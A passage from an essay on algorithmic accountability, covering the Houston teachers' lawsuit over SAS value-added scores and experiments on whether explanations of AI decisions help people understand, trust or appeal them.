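To check a score, a teacher would have needed the test results that SAS had attributed to their pupils, the formula, and either the program or someone able to rerun it. A value-added score also depends on how other pupils did, so the results of the teacher's own pupils would not have been enough. A counterfactual such as "With better test results you would have kept your job" would have been true but would not have helped the teacher find a mistake. A justification would not have helped either, because the district could have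 given excellent reasons for rewarding pupils' progress without showing that it had measured that progress correctly.

Checking the arithmetic would not have settled every complaint. Education Week reports that the method put teachers of high-achieving pupils and of pupils learning English at risk of lower scores. It could therefore be a poor fit for those teachers even if SAS calculated everything correctly. One of the nine, Daniel Santos, had won awards for his teaching but was rated "ineffective". A fixed formula cannot take such awards into account, but a person could consider them as a reason to overrule the rating.

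The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), issued in May by the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, considered the conflict between a company's secrecy and the constitutional right to due process. The court allowed the teachers to proceed with their claim that they had been denied a fair procedure, and the parties settled that October. The American Federation of Teachers announced that the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The teachers won without ever receiving an explanation. Ana could not do the same, because the constitutional right they relied on binds public bodies, not private lenders.

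### What people do with explanations

An explanation with the right facts helps only if people understand and use it. Experiments do not clearly favor one kind of explanation. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), participants used software that predicts how business processes will turn out. They found rules the easiest explanations to understand and the most satisfying. Counterfactuals improved their performance but satisfied them less. Lists of feature contributions may have made them less willing to agree with an inaccurate model, as someone looking for errors needs to be. None of the explanations changed how confident they were in their decisions.

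People do not always prefer contrastive explanations either. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compared them with full explanations of a software agent's behavior in six scenarios. Participants preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others. They showed no significant preference in the fifth and split into two camps in the sixth. Overall, they did not rate the quality of contrastive explanations higher.

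Many people barely read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice on their own, then saw an AI system's suggestion with an explanation and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent, but many missed an attention check that the researchers had hidden in the explanation, though it may have been too hard to spot. Those who took less than two seconds over the second choice were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for those who took more than twenty. Harder cases probably took longer, so this does not show that reading explanations reduces accuracy. But the overall improvement may have come mostly from the suggestions rather than the explanations.

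In all three experiments, people judged a system's output as outsiders. Someone who has just lost a case or been refused a loan has more reason to read closely, but may also be more easily reassured. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in two experiments that people regard proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge. A hearing and more understandable decisions both narrowed the gap.

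Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin measured how explanations affect appeals. They asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. According to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of November 2026, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust, also on a seven-point scale, was 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one.

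The intention to appeal was 5.26 among people who received no explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. A general description of the system therefore discouraged appeals almost as much as an account of the person's own case, although a general description can't show whether anything went wrong in that case. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. A court could perhaps gain much of this trust with a courteous explanation that contained nothing anyone could check.

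The press release presents these results as evidence that explanations strengthen trust and legitimacy. A drop in appeals is good if the people who give up had no case, but not if the court had made a mistake. The published averages don't separate these two cases. The participants also only imagined losing, and *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the trust people report from how much they rely on a system.

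The gap in the evidence extends beyond this one study. *AI and justice* (2026), a Nuffield Foundation evidence review, found that evaluations of AI in the justice system mostly measure efficiency and task performance, with less focus on fairness and on whether people understand what happens to them. A more informative experiment would put a mistake in half of the decisions and count the appeals in each half. An explanation that helps people contest decisions should increase appeals against the faulty decisions but not against the sound ones.
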